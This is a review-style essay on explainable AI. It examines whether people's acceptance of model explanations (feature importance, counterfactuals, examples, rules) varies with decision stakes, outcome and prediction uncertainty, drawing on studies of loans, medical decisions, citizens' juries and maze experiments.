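# Whether Users' Acceptance of AI Explanations Depends on the Decision and on the Uncertainty of the Prediction

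## What it means to accept an explanation, and what could change it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make a model's output understandable to the people who use it or are affected by it. In lending, for example, a model predicts whether an applicant will repay, and the system shows the prediction with an explanation, a short account of why the model made it. Most systems give the same kind of explanation in every case, but some researchers think the kind should depend on the decision or on how uncertain the prediction is. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the kind of explanation according to the kind of uncertainty in the prediction. They expect that explanations fitted to the case could make users more willing to accept them.

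In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a bank for $20,000 to repair her roof. She earns $38,000 a year, started her job eight months ago and missed a credit card payment last spring. A model predicts with 58% confidence that she will not repay. A loan officer makes the final decision and refuses the loan.

### Four explanations of one refusal

The system could explain its prediction in any of these ways:

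- Feature importance: her short time in the job and the missed payment pushed the prediction towards refusal, while her income pushed it slightly the other way.
- Counterfactual: if she earned $6,000 more a year, the model would have predicted that she repays.
- Similar past cases: of the three earlier applicants most like her, two did not repay.
- Rule: the model nearly always predicts default when an applicant has under a year in the job and a missed payment in the past twelve months.

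All four appear in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers. Most feature-importance explanations come from two methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP calculates how much the prediction changes when an input is added to a combination of the others, and averages that change over all the possible combinations. LIME fits a simple linear model to the large model's behavior near this one case, and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Counterfactuals are one kind of contrastive explanation, which compares the case with another case or outcome. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) tried two other kinds. One compares the refused applicant with somebody who got a loan, and the other compares her with her own earlier self, at a time when she would have got it.

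Explanations with the same name can carry different information. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built all four kinds for a loan task with 288 participants. Their example-based explanation showed the three nearest applicants in the training data with the model's prediction for each, whereas Lai and colleagues describe the usual form as showing the real outcomes. This matters to the loan officer because two neighbours who defaulted are some evidence that the woman will too, while two neighbours whom the model would also refuse show only that the model is consistent. The rule needs the same caution. Cau and Spano required a precision of 95%, which means that the model gives the same prediction to at least 95% of the cases that fit the rule, not that 95% of those applicants fail to repay.

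### Liking, going along and deciding well

"Accepting" an explanation can mean several things, and studies often don't distinguish them. Explanation acceptability is how far a user judges the explanation adequate. Researchers measure it with ratings of usefulness, completeness or clarity, or by asking which explanation people prefer. Prediction acceptance is the user's stated or actual willingness to follow the model's output. Decision quality is separate from both, and is whether the user's final decision was correct.

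The loan example shows how an officer can like an explanation, accept a prediction or make a good decision without doing the other two. Suppose he finds the counterfactual clear and complete but thinks the model is too harsh on new employees. He grants the loan and the applicant defaults. He liked the explanation, but he rejected the prediction and decided badly. Alternatively, he finds the explanation useless but refuses the loan anyway because he has forty files to get through, and she would have repaid. He accepted the prediction, but he disliked the explanation and decided badly. This is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong prediction, while underreliance means rejecting a correct one. In a third case, he dislikes the explanation, overrules the model and grants the loan, and she repays it in full.

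Researchers can measure users' different responses to an explanation separately. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, offer separate methods for satisfaction, for trust and reliance, and for the joint performance of human and machine. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, asked participants separately whether an explanation was complete and whether it made them want to act on the prediction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) treats an explanation's ability to convince users to accept the prediction as a separate property. Six of the studies it covers measured this property by how much users changed their own prediction after seeing the explanation.

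Experiments suggest that welcoming an explanation, following the AI's advice and answering correctly do not always go together. Nurse schedulers in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations, but did not accept significantly more of the system's advice when they had them. Worryingly, eye tracking showed their attention moving to the explanation and away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who got a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Similarly, participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) grew more confident as the task went on, but they answered 49.8% of questions correctly when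 they saw only the AI's answer and 48.8% once they also had the explanation.

People can also make better decisions with an explanation they like less. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 179 people four loan applications, two with a correct prediction and two with a wrong one, and recorded each decision before and after an explanation. Participants were most satisfied with rules and least satisfied with counterfactuals, but only those who saw counterfactuals improved significantly, by 0.31 correct decisions out of four. Cau and Spano also found that counterfactuals were harder to understand and raised accuracy. Two loan experiments are still limited evidence. In the first, the model predicted the outcome of each application at a Dutch lender, so a decision counted as correct if it matched that outcome, whether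 or not the borrower would have repaid.

Chae and colleagues also observed overreliance directly. Their participants agreed with slightly more than three of the four predictions on average. Two of the four were wrong, so the average participant must have agreed with at least one wrong prediction.

### How sure the model is

Confidence, the 58% in the woman's file, is the number a system shows for how certain one prediction is. It is usually the probability that the model assigns to the answer it picked. If the numbers are well calibrated, about 58 of every hundred predictions shown at 58% are right. Lai and colleagues warn that some deep learning models are overconfident, and that researchers have seldom discussed whether users can understand these numbers.

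Some studies show participants a different quantity under the same name. Cau and Spano converted the model's epistemic uncertainty (explained below) into a score from 0% to 100%, and their low-confidence cases scored between 9% and 43%. A model that picks the more likely of two answers gives it a probability of at least 50%, so a score of 9% cannot be the chance that the prediction is right. A participant who read it that way would have concluded that the other answer was 91% likely.

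A prediction can have middling confidence for two different reasons. Suppose the bank has 400 old files much like the woman's, and 232 of those people defaulted while 168 repaid. The model has plenty of similar cases to learn from, but the prediction is uncertain because their outcomes are mixed. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Another 400 similar files would not reduce it, though a new kind of information, such as her rent, might help separate the people who repay from those who do not.

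Now a beekeeper applies. He is paid twice a year, after each harvest, and the bank has seen only three people like him. The model may well show 58% for him too, but here the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having too little data on cases like his. Data on more beekeepers would reduce it. An officer who sees only the number cannot tell the two applicants apart, although he might want to treat them differently. He could reasonably ask whether any explanation of the beekeeper's prediction is worth reading, given how little relevant data the model had.

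### What studies mean by context

The stakes of a decision are what the person affected could gain or lose, such as the woman's dry house or a film viewer's evening. Ahn and Alikhani gave each of their 698 participants one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a driving app that predicts a late arrival, and a film recommendation. They chose scenarios that differed in stakes, in the professional knowledge needed to follow the reasoning, in time pressure, and in whether the news was good or bad for the recipient.

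The outcome of the decision, the time available, the user's role and the law could each plausibly change which explanation works. A refused applicant can use a counterfactual as advice on what to change, which an approved applicant doesn't need. An officer with two minutes per file can't use a long list of inputs. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) argues that quick decisions call for simple explanations, and that a data scientist, a radiologist and a loan applicant need different content. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of expert views on European data protection law, the suitable explanation also depends on the sector, the country and the rules that apply.

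Whether the user makes the decision or is subject to it deserves more attention than it usually gets. The loan officer wants to know whether to believe the prediction, while the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do. The counterfactual that she would have been approved with $6,000 more income could show the officer how close her case is to the threshold but still seem useless to her. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of feasibility and trust best predicted satisfaction, so an explanation based on a change she cannot make is likely to dissatisfy her. Chae and colleagues, like Cau and Spano, gave their participants the officer's role. Ahn and Alikhani gave theirs the applicant's role, which involves no loan decision, so they could measure what participants thought of the explanations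 but not whether the explanations improved decisions.

Stakes are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Cau and Spano describe their loan task as high-stakes because they paid a bonus for correct decisions. The bonus gives participants more to gain, but it doesn't raise the stakes for the applicant, who is only a record in a dataset.

Comparisons between real decisions have a different weakness, because the parts of context tend to vary together. Ahn and Alikhani's participants rated the refused loan as both higher in stakes and more urgent than the film recommendations. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compares loans with online advertising and acknowledges that the theory behind the comparison may not be the only explanation for the differences it found.

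"Context" has other meanings in this literature. Maruf and colleagues use it to mean the background information a user has and the user's goal. Zhu and colleagues call an explanation method context-independent if it gives the same type of explanation in every case, and they focus on how uncertain the model is about the case. Evidence that people want different explanations for loans than for films therefore has little bearing on Zhu and colleagues' proposal.

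### Two claims about interaction

The two claims to examine are that the best kind of explanation depends on the decision and that it depends on the model's uncertainty. Both are claims about an interaction effect, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

Suppose people rate two kinds of explanation from 1 to 7, for a refused loan and for a film recommendation. These invented averages would support the first claim:

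| | Refused loan | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 4 | 6 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 4 |

Switching from feature importance to a counterfactual adds two points for the loan and costs two points for the film. The effect of the explanation differs by four points between the decisions, and a system that switched would please people more than one that did not. The next set would not support the claim:

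| | Refused loan | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 4 | 5 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 6 |

The decision matters here, since every rating is a point higher for films. The explanation matters too, since the counterfactual raises ratings by exactly one point in both columns. Because that gain is the same in both, there is no interaction, and the designer should use counterfactuals everywhere.

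An interaction between the kind of explanation and the decision is not enough reason to use different explanations for different decisions. If counterfactual explanations scored two points higher than feature importance for loans and half a point higher for films, the size of their advantage would depend on the decision, but they would still score higher for both. Guidance to vary the kind of explanation would be justified only if the order reversed, or at least if the advantage disappeared for one of the decisions, so that something else, such as cost or reading time, could settle the choice.

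For the second claim, one column is for the woman with 400 near-twins and the other is for the beekeeper, and the arithmetic is the same. The cells can also hold acceptance rates or correct decisions instead of ratings, but a reversal in one measure would not guarantee a reversal in the others.

An experiment has to fill all four cells to test either claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking task that can test the claim about uncertainty. It crosses three explanation conditions (one of them no explanation) with high and low AI certainty, and with correct and incorrect advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested the interaction between four explanation conditions and two datasets, and found no significant interaction for accuracy (p = 0.75).

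Testing each group separately is a poor substitute for testing whether an effect differs between groups. Chae and colleagues told some participants that the model was 63% accurate and others that it was 96% accurate. Counterfactuals added 0.45 correct decisions in the first group, which was significant, and 0.15 in the second, which was not. They never tested the difference between these two gains, so the results don't establish that the effect of counterfactuals depends on the stated accuracy.

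## Whether people want explanations more when the stakes are higher

It seems natural that a person facing prison would want an explanation more than a person choosing dinner. If so, a designer could provide explanations only for the decisions that matter most. Testing this requires comparing high-stakes and low-stakes decisions, each with and without an explanation.

### A prison sentence and a meal plan

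*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) used short descriptions of a process in which an AI model helped to set either a convict's prison sentence or a customer's meal plan. The descriptions also varied six other factors, including whether the model was a black box or interpretable, meaning that a person could examine it and understand exactly why it made a decision. Each of the seven factors had two options, and the 128 descriptions covered every combination, so both decisions appeared with both kinds of model.

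Ashoori and Weisz recruited 362 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and discarded the work of 42 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 320 rated one prison description and one meal description. These are the average ratings of how trustworthy the process was, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Factor | Average trust | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | meal plan 2.4, prison sentence 2.0 | yes |
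| Interpretability | interpretable 2.4, black box 2.1 | yes |
| Information about training and test data | available 2.4, not available 2.0 | yes |
| Who built the model | data scientists 2.3, automatic method 2.1 | yes |
| Information about decisions for other people | available 2.3, not available 2.2 | yes |
| Information about the model's confidence | available 2.3, not available 2.2 | no (p = 0.09) |
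| Who makes the final decision | human 2.3, AI 2.2 | no |

The large effect of information about the data is partly due to how trust was measured, because one of the four statements behind the trust score was that the decision maker needs more information about how the model was trained and tested. But the same information also made people like the process more and think it more technically competent.

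Interpretability raised trust by about 0.3 points, and the gain did not differ significantly between prison sentences and meal plans. Ashoori and Weisz therefore recommend interpretable models for both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. At least one participant disagreed, saying that a life sentence without an explanation is much worse than a taco without one.

The missing interaction doesn't show that people care equally about explanations for low-stakes and high-stakes decisions, because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more data than detecting either effect. If interpretability really added 0.2 points for meal plans and 0.4 for prison sentences, this experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. The results do support explaining low-stakes decisions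 too.

Telling people that the AI's confidence would be available raised trust by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the AI made the decision alone, but made almost no difference when a human made the decision. Participants never saw an actual confidence number or explanation, only a sentence saying one would be available.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) also found, in two experiments on bail with 200 people each, that participants expected both AI and human decision-makers to justify their decisions. Every case was high-stakes, so the experiments can't show whether people would expect less justification for a low-stakes decision, such as a meal plan.

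### Asking people how much an explanation matters

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people directly about their demand for explanations instead of inferring it from trust ratings. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, 170 people read about twenty uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each AI be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

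The pattern held in representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons. Both groups rated explainability as about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. But nearly all the uses that involved allocating something scarce, such as jobs or medical care, were also high-stakes, so these studies could not separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of stakes.

A further study with 84 people changed the stakes while keeping the use the same. It covered five decisions:

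- who gets a vaccine
- whom rescuers help first after a hurricane
- which insurance claims to approve
- whom to hire
- which standby passengers get a seat

Each scenario had a high-stakes and a low-stakes version, and the resource being shared out was either scarce or plentiful. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. This is the best evidence that stakes themselves increase the demand for explanations, because it compares versions of the same scenario. But every participant saw all the versions and could easily notice what was changing. None of the seven studies tested this with separate groups for high and low stakes.

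Another difficulty with importance ratings is that a person who thinks a decision matters more may rate everything about it as more important. A survey only about explanations can't detect this, but Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked about several qualities at once in a pilot survey of 150 American participants. Their paper, *Position*, argues that researchers should build AI that reasons the way its users do, and the survey is meant to support that argument.

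Participants thought of their own examples of low-stakes and high-stakes uses. They mostly named films and restaurants for the first and medicine for the second. They then rated how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI for such uses, on a scale from 0 to 5. All five ratings were higher for high-stakes uses:

| Quality of the AI | Increase from low to high stakes | 95% confidence interval |
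|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation that is easy to understand | 0.80 | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Corrects for systematic errors or biases | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| High accuracy and reliability | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Its decision strategy can be adjusted in advance | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Decides in a similar way to how you would | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.62 |

Explanations gained the most, but only 0.15 points more than accuracy, and Keswani and colleagues did not test whether the two increases differed. Much of the 0.80-point gain may therefore reflect a general feeling that high-stakes AI should be good in every way. The quality that the paper argues for, deciding as the user would, gained the least. Participants also rated an explanation of how the AI will make its decisions, which they could read before using it, whereas the woman refused a loan wants an explanation of one decision after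 it has been made.

In another part of the survey, participants chose between three equally accurate kinds of AI for sixteen uses, from rewriting an email to deciding whom a missile should target. One could not explain how it reached its output. The other two explained themselves truthfully, but one used reasoning that could feel foreign, while the other reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". That flattering description may by itself have led some participants to choose it.

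A significant majority chose the human-like AI for five of the sixteen uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical resources, bail and military targeting. People leaned towards the AI that could not explain itself for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather. These choices fit the idea that people want explanations when the stakes are high, but people also leaned towards the AI that could not explain itself for judging investment risk and flagging credit card fraud, where mistakes can be expensive. They seem to want human-like reasoning when a decision calls for moral judgment and to be content with machine reasoning when it calls for calculation.

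### What people choose when an explanation costs accuracy

In all these surveys, people could ask for an explanation without giving up any accuracy. A designer who picks a simple model because people can follow its reasoning may have to accept more errors, so Nussberger and colleagues also asked people to choose between explainability and accuracy. They moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The 112 people in the first of these studies leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

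This is surprising because people rated explanations as more important under the same conditions. Both results can hold if higher stakes make explanations more important but increase the importance of accuracy even more. A patient can care more about the reasons for a cancer diagnosis than for a film recommendation, and still be less willing to risk a wrong diagnosis than a bad recommendation in exchange for an explanation.

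Nussberger and colleagues repeated the study with 1,344 people, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. People again preferred accuracy, and high stakes again strengthened that preference, but the effect of stakes was extremely small. The slider also offered an unrealistic trade-off, because nobody would build an AI that was "not at all accurate". Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have made accuracy more attractive by defining it in terms of making fewer mistakes.

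Two citizens' juries in England considered a more realistic choice. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear from experts, discuss a policy question for several days and then vote. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on 36 jurors, half in Manchester and half in Coventry, who met for five days in February 2019. For each of four decisions they chose between three systems. The votes were:

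| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

According to *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator) and The Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the organisers deliberately made jurors choose between accuracy and explanations to see how much the jurors valued explanations and why. The organisers chose the accuracy figures for the same reason, and the figures don't describe real systems. The report notes that some experts consider such a trade-off artificial.

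Stakes alone can't account for these votes. Jurors were most willing to go without an explanation in the decisions about stroke and kidney failure, even though both conditions can kill. The same difference appeared when jurors rated the importance of explanations without voting for a system. Only 10 of the 36 thought it very or fairly important for a stroke patient to receive an explanation, compared with 24 for a job applicant and 26 for an offender.

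The jurors' reasons suggest that they were thinking about what a person could do with an explanation. Stroke patients need fast, correct treatment and rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won. But a rejected job applicant could use the reasons to do better next time, and an offender could use them in rehabilitation. Jurors also doubted that there was a single best person for a job, which made accuracy less valuable in hiring. They worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people find the bias and challenge unfair decisions.

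By this reasoning, the woman who wants to repair her roof is more like the job applicant than the stroke patient. She can apply again, and she may suspect that the model is unfair to people who have just changed jobs. But the juries didn't consider loans, and 36 people are too few to settle the matter. The two juries also disagreed about hiring. The Manchester jurors split their votes equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes, because in the medical cases jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, who spoke for the people affected, whereas in the other cases they heard from people who would use the system.

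The juries and Keswani and colleagues' survey both covered kidney allocation, with opposite results. When all the systems were equally accurate, the survey's American participants ranked an easily understood, human-like AI first and the AI that couldn't explain itself below several others. When having an explanation meant losing 10 or 20 points of accuracy, 33 of the 36 English jurors chose accuracy over the explanation. The groups and the questions differ in other ways too, but the loss of accuracy is the obvious difference. A survey that leaves out this loss will make the demand for explanations look firmer than it is.

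However, many explanations don't make a model less accurate. SHAP and LIME describe a model without changing it, so a bank can add them to its most accurate model. The jurors' votes are a reason not to replace an accurate medical model with a less accurate one that is easier to explain, but they don't show that patients would refuse an explanation added to the accurate one.

### Whether people check the explanations they ask for

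Reading an explanation takes time and effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. A user can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or rely on the AI without checking. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort, but the user gets a wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong. On this account, people check an explanation when checking is much easier than doing the task themselves, or when the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

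They tested the account with mazes. Participants had to find the true exit among four, and an AI suggested an answer. In some conditions the AI also explained its answer by highlighting a path through the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could catch the mistake.

Overreliance depended on how much effort checking took. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths did not detectably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes, but they did in large ones, where finding the exit unaided was hard. A second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance was higher with the directions than with the highlights, though both described the same path.

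The fourth study varied the reward. Its 114 participants all solved large mazes, half of them with highlighted paths and half with only the AI's answer. Everyone earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the task and $0.50 in the other. The design implies that the AI was wrong in about a quarter of the mazes, so a participant who always caught its mistakes would gain about 12 cents per maze at the high rate and a quarter of a cent at the low rate. Participants therefore had hardly any reason to look for walls unless they were earning the high rate.

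People overrelied less when the bonus was large. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). The figures appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about two and a half times as high with the small bonus as with the large one. Highlighted paths had a larger effect, estimated at 2.47 (interval 1.72 to 3.36).

This doesn't show that a larger reward makes people use explanations more, because Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the explanation in separate models and did not test the interaction between them. People with the higher bonus may have checked the highlighted paths more carefully, or they may have worked harder on the maze. The half who saw no explanation could only have worked harder on the maze.

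A fifth study, with 76 people, comes closer to measuring demand by how much people will give up for an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They were willing to give up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for highlighted paths than for written directions. So people do give up credits for explanations that save them effort. But the study varied the difficulty of the task, not the stakes, and none of these experiments made a comparable measurement for a decision that affects somebody else.

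Whether the account holds may also depend on the task. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies with similar hypotheses, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not appear to be large. Their explanation, which is plausible but came after the fact, is that even the hard version was easy because participants could skim five paragraphs for key words.

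The loan officer's main obstacle is that he can't check a loan explanation the way a user can check a highlighted path through a maze, where a wrong answer visibly crosses a wall. A feature-importance explanation shows him what influenced the model, but he can't tell from it whether the woman would repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit for SHAP. If reading the explanation doesn't help him catch errors, a larger reward for being right gives him little reason to read it.

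They suggest that high stakes could discourage people from relying on an AI, because being right is worth more. But their maze task was low-stakes, and they warn that the findings may not apply to decisions such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend. The fear of causing a loss could change how people weigh drawbacks and benefits, and could affect overreliance however difficult the task or the explanation is. They also cite evidence that cognitive biases persist among experts in high-stakes work, including a finding that around 10 to 15% of medical diagnoses are wrong and that three quarters of these errors are due to cognitive factors.

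The bonus went to the person doing the checking, as in Cau and Spano's loan task. In a bank, the applicant's stakes affect the loan officer's effort only if he cares what happens to her or the bank penalizes him for mistakes.

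## Which kinds of explanation people prefer in different decisions

One common view is that good explanations are contrastive and selective. They show why one outcome occurred rather than another, and they give only the most relevant causes. Ahn and Alikhani trace this view to Tim Miller, who in 2019 drew on social science research to describe what people want from explanations. If the view holds for every decision, designers can always give a short comparison.

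Some evidence supports the contrastive half of this view. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who saw counterfactuals had an average satisfaction score of 27.83, compared with 22.79 for people who saw causal explanations, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Ahn and Alikhani tested the view with more kinds of explanation and several decisions.

### Six explanations of one decision

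They recruited 839 people online and dropped those who skipped questions or barely touched the rankings, which left 698. The six scenarios were the refused loan, the late arrival, and a good and a bad version of both the medical diagnosis and the film recommendation. After reading one of them, everyone ranked the same six kinds of explanation. For the woman who wants to repair her roof, they could look like this:

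| Kind | What she might read |
|---|---|
| Complete | The model predicted that you would not repay because you started your job eight months ago, missed a card payment last spring, earn $38,000 and asked for $20,000. |
| Counterfactual | You would have got the loan if you earned $6,000 more a year. |
| Contrast with another person | An applicant who had spent three years in her job got the loan. |
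| Contrast with your own past | Two years ago, in your old job and with no missed payments, you would have got the loan. |
| Short example | The bank also refused another applicant who had just changed jobs. |
| Detailed example | The bank also refused another applicant with a new job, a missed payment, a similar income and a similar request. |

The counterfactual and the two contrasts are contrastive because they compare her refusal with an approval, whereas the two examples compare it with another refusal.

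Participants ranked the six explanations for detail, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and overall preference. They ranked the complete explanation first and the short example last on every measure. The counterfactual was second to last for detail and understandability, and the detailed example was second to last for trustworthiness and usefulness. Trustworthiness meant stated willingness to act on the AI's output, so it is the closest of the five measures to prediction acceptance.

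These results go against the common view, but they don't show which half of it is wrong. All the contrastive explanations were short, and the complete explanation contained no comparison. People who ranked the complete explanation first may have wanted more causes, or they may have disliked comparisons. Detail can't be the whole reason, because the detailed example also covered all the causes and did badly. A detailed contrastive explanation would have helped settle this, but Ahn and Alikhani treated contrastive explanations as short by definition.

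Participants also found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but they thought it helped them most to understand the decision. Even so, the word they used most often to explain their rankings was "easy" (126 times), while "detailed" came up only 34 times. The qualities people praise in explanations may therefore be a poor guide to which explanation they will choose.

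### How the ranking changed between decisions

For the refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with another person, and the complete explanation was less popular than in the other scenarios. For the late arrival, the contrast with the past was about as popular as the complete explanation. The contrast was that heavy snow would delay the drivers, whereas on their usual trips there was no snow and they arrived on time. For the bad diagnosis, the contrast with another person was about as popular as the complete explanation. Ahn and Alikhani name no explanation that was as popular as the complete one for the good diagnosis or either film recommendation.

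The counterfactual therefore ranked near the bottom on some measures overall but at the top for loans. A reversal like this could justify giving different explanations for different decisions. In Ahn and Alikhani's statistical models, the loan scenario is also associated with higher rankings for the counterfactual on four of the five measures. At least for explanation acceptability, this is evidence that the best kind of explanation depends on the decision.

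These results are much weaker evidence that the best kind of explanation depends on the stakes. The loan, the late arrival and the bad diagnosis had higher stakes than the films, but they were also more urgent, and all three were bad news. If high stakes made people want one particular kind of explanation, that kind should have stood out in all three scenarios, but they had no shared favourite.

Ahn and Alikhani's discussion describes contrastive explanations as less effective when time is short or when the outcome is a win or a loss, but their results show contrastive explanations doing well in several scenarios, including the late arrival and the refused loan.

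The explanations also differed in the facts they mentioned. The counterfactual for the loan mentioned employment and income, which participants in that scenario often named as critical (17 times each). One called unemployment "the most critical problem". People who already believe these factors are critical may like any explanation that mentions them, so the counterfactual may have done well because of its content rather than its form. It might have done worse if it had mentioned age or marital status, because 32 participants in the loan and film scenarios objected to demographic information as useless or irrelevant.

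People's preferences between kinds of explanation can reverse even when the stakes barely change. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. He analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Participants compared a full explanation with a shorter contrastive one. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the pancake situations and the full explanation in the third. The stakes were low in all three, so something else must have caused the reversal.

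Winikoff suggests that a contrast helps only if it is with the alternative the person had in mind. In the third pancake situation, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which is what someone who had never thought of tossing it would want to know. Similarly, if the woman who applied for the roof loan wonders why the bank didn't offer her a smaller loan, a comparison with an applicant who got the full $20,000 won't answer her question.

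Winikoff's results also show that the explanations people prefer are not always the ones that produce more trust. For each system, people clearly preferred the full explanation in one situation. Yet those who had seen contrastive explanations throughout trusted both systems more than those who had seen full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two situations, people who had seen full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had seen no explanation.

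### Who preferred which explanation

Preferences depended on more than the decision. Ahn and Alikhani looked for personal and cognitive factors, and the strongest predictor was how much people thought an explanation helped them understand why the decision was made. This is close to circular, because understandability was one of the five measures it predicted.

Personal characteristics mattered much less. People with more education found the complete explanation more understandable, and people who felt less able to make sense of the situation found the short example more useful. Gender was only indirectly connected to preferences. Men were more likely to describe themselves as rational decision-makers, and people who did so reported slightly more motivation and ability to look into a decision. Most of these links were weak, with standardized coefficients of about 0.1. The paper is also inconsistent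 about counterfactuals, because the text describes them as more popular with people who felt able to make sense of the situation, but the coefficients are negative.

Thirteen participants wrote that they disliked all comparisons, and on average they ranked the complete explanation first. Fourteen disliked comparisons with other people, and their top choice on average was the counterfactual, which compares the person only with a hypothetical version of themselves. The 17 who liked comparisons with similar or typical people ranked the detailed example first, although it was unpopular overall. These groups are small, and people were explaining rankings they had just made, so their comments were bound to fit the rankings fairly well. But the comments suggest that the overall averages combine people with opposite preferences. The bank would probably learn more by asking the woman what kind of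 explanation she wants than by guessing from her education or gender.

### Separating the stakes from the outcome

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, by Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, reports two studies, and the second separates stakes from outcome. In both, people repeatedly chose between two explanations that differed in three ways:

- Format: a counterfactual or a feature-importance ranking. A one-sided ranking listed only the inputs that favoured the decision, while a two-sided ranking also listed inputs that counted against it.
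- Length: three inputs or six.
- Specificity: specific inputs, such as a particular basketball website, or general ones, such as "sports websites".

In the first study, 216 people chose which explanations they preferred for online advertisements and for refused loans. For advertisements, they preferred one-sided rankings to counterfactuals. According to the published estimates, a person with average preferences would choose the ranking about 77% of the time if the two explanations were otherwise alike. For refused loans, they did not clearly prefer any format. They also preferred specific inputs for loans and general ones for advertisements, but they preferred six inputs to three for both.

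A loan usually matters more than an advertisement, but the two differ in many other ways. For example, all the loans in this study were refused, and people apply for loans but not for advertisements. Ramon and colleagues think timing explains the reversal in specificity. People see advertisements early, when they have only a general idea of what they might buy. They get a loan decision after they have applied, when they are thinking about details.

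The second study covered only loans. Its 960 participants each saw one of four cases: a loan for a laptop ($900 to $2,500) or a mortgage ($100,000 to $180,000), which the bank had either refused or granted. The percentages below, calculated from the published estimates, show how often a person with average preferences would choose the first option over the second:

| Choice | Laptop loan refused | Mortgage refused | Laptop loan granted | Mortgage granted |
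|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual over two-sided ranking | 43% | 51% | 14% | 17% |
| Six inputs over three | 52% | 64% | 68% | 67% |
| Specific inputs over general ones | 73% | 79% | 73% | 72% |

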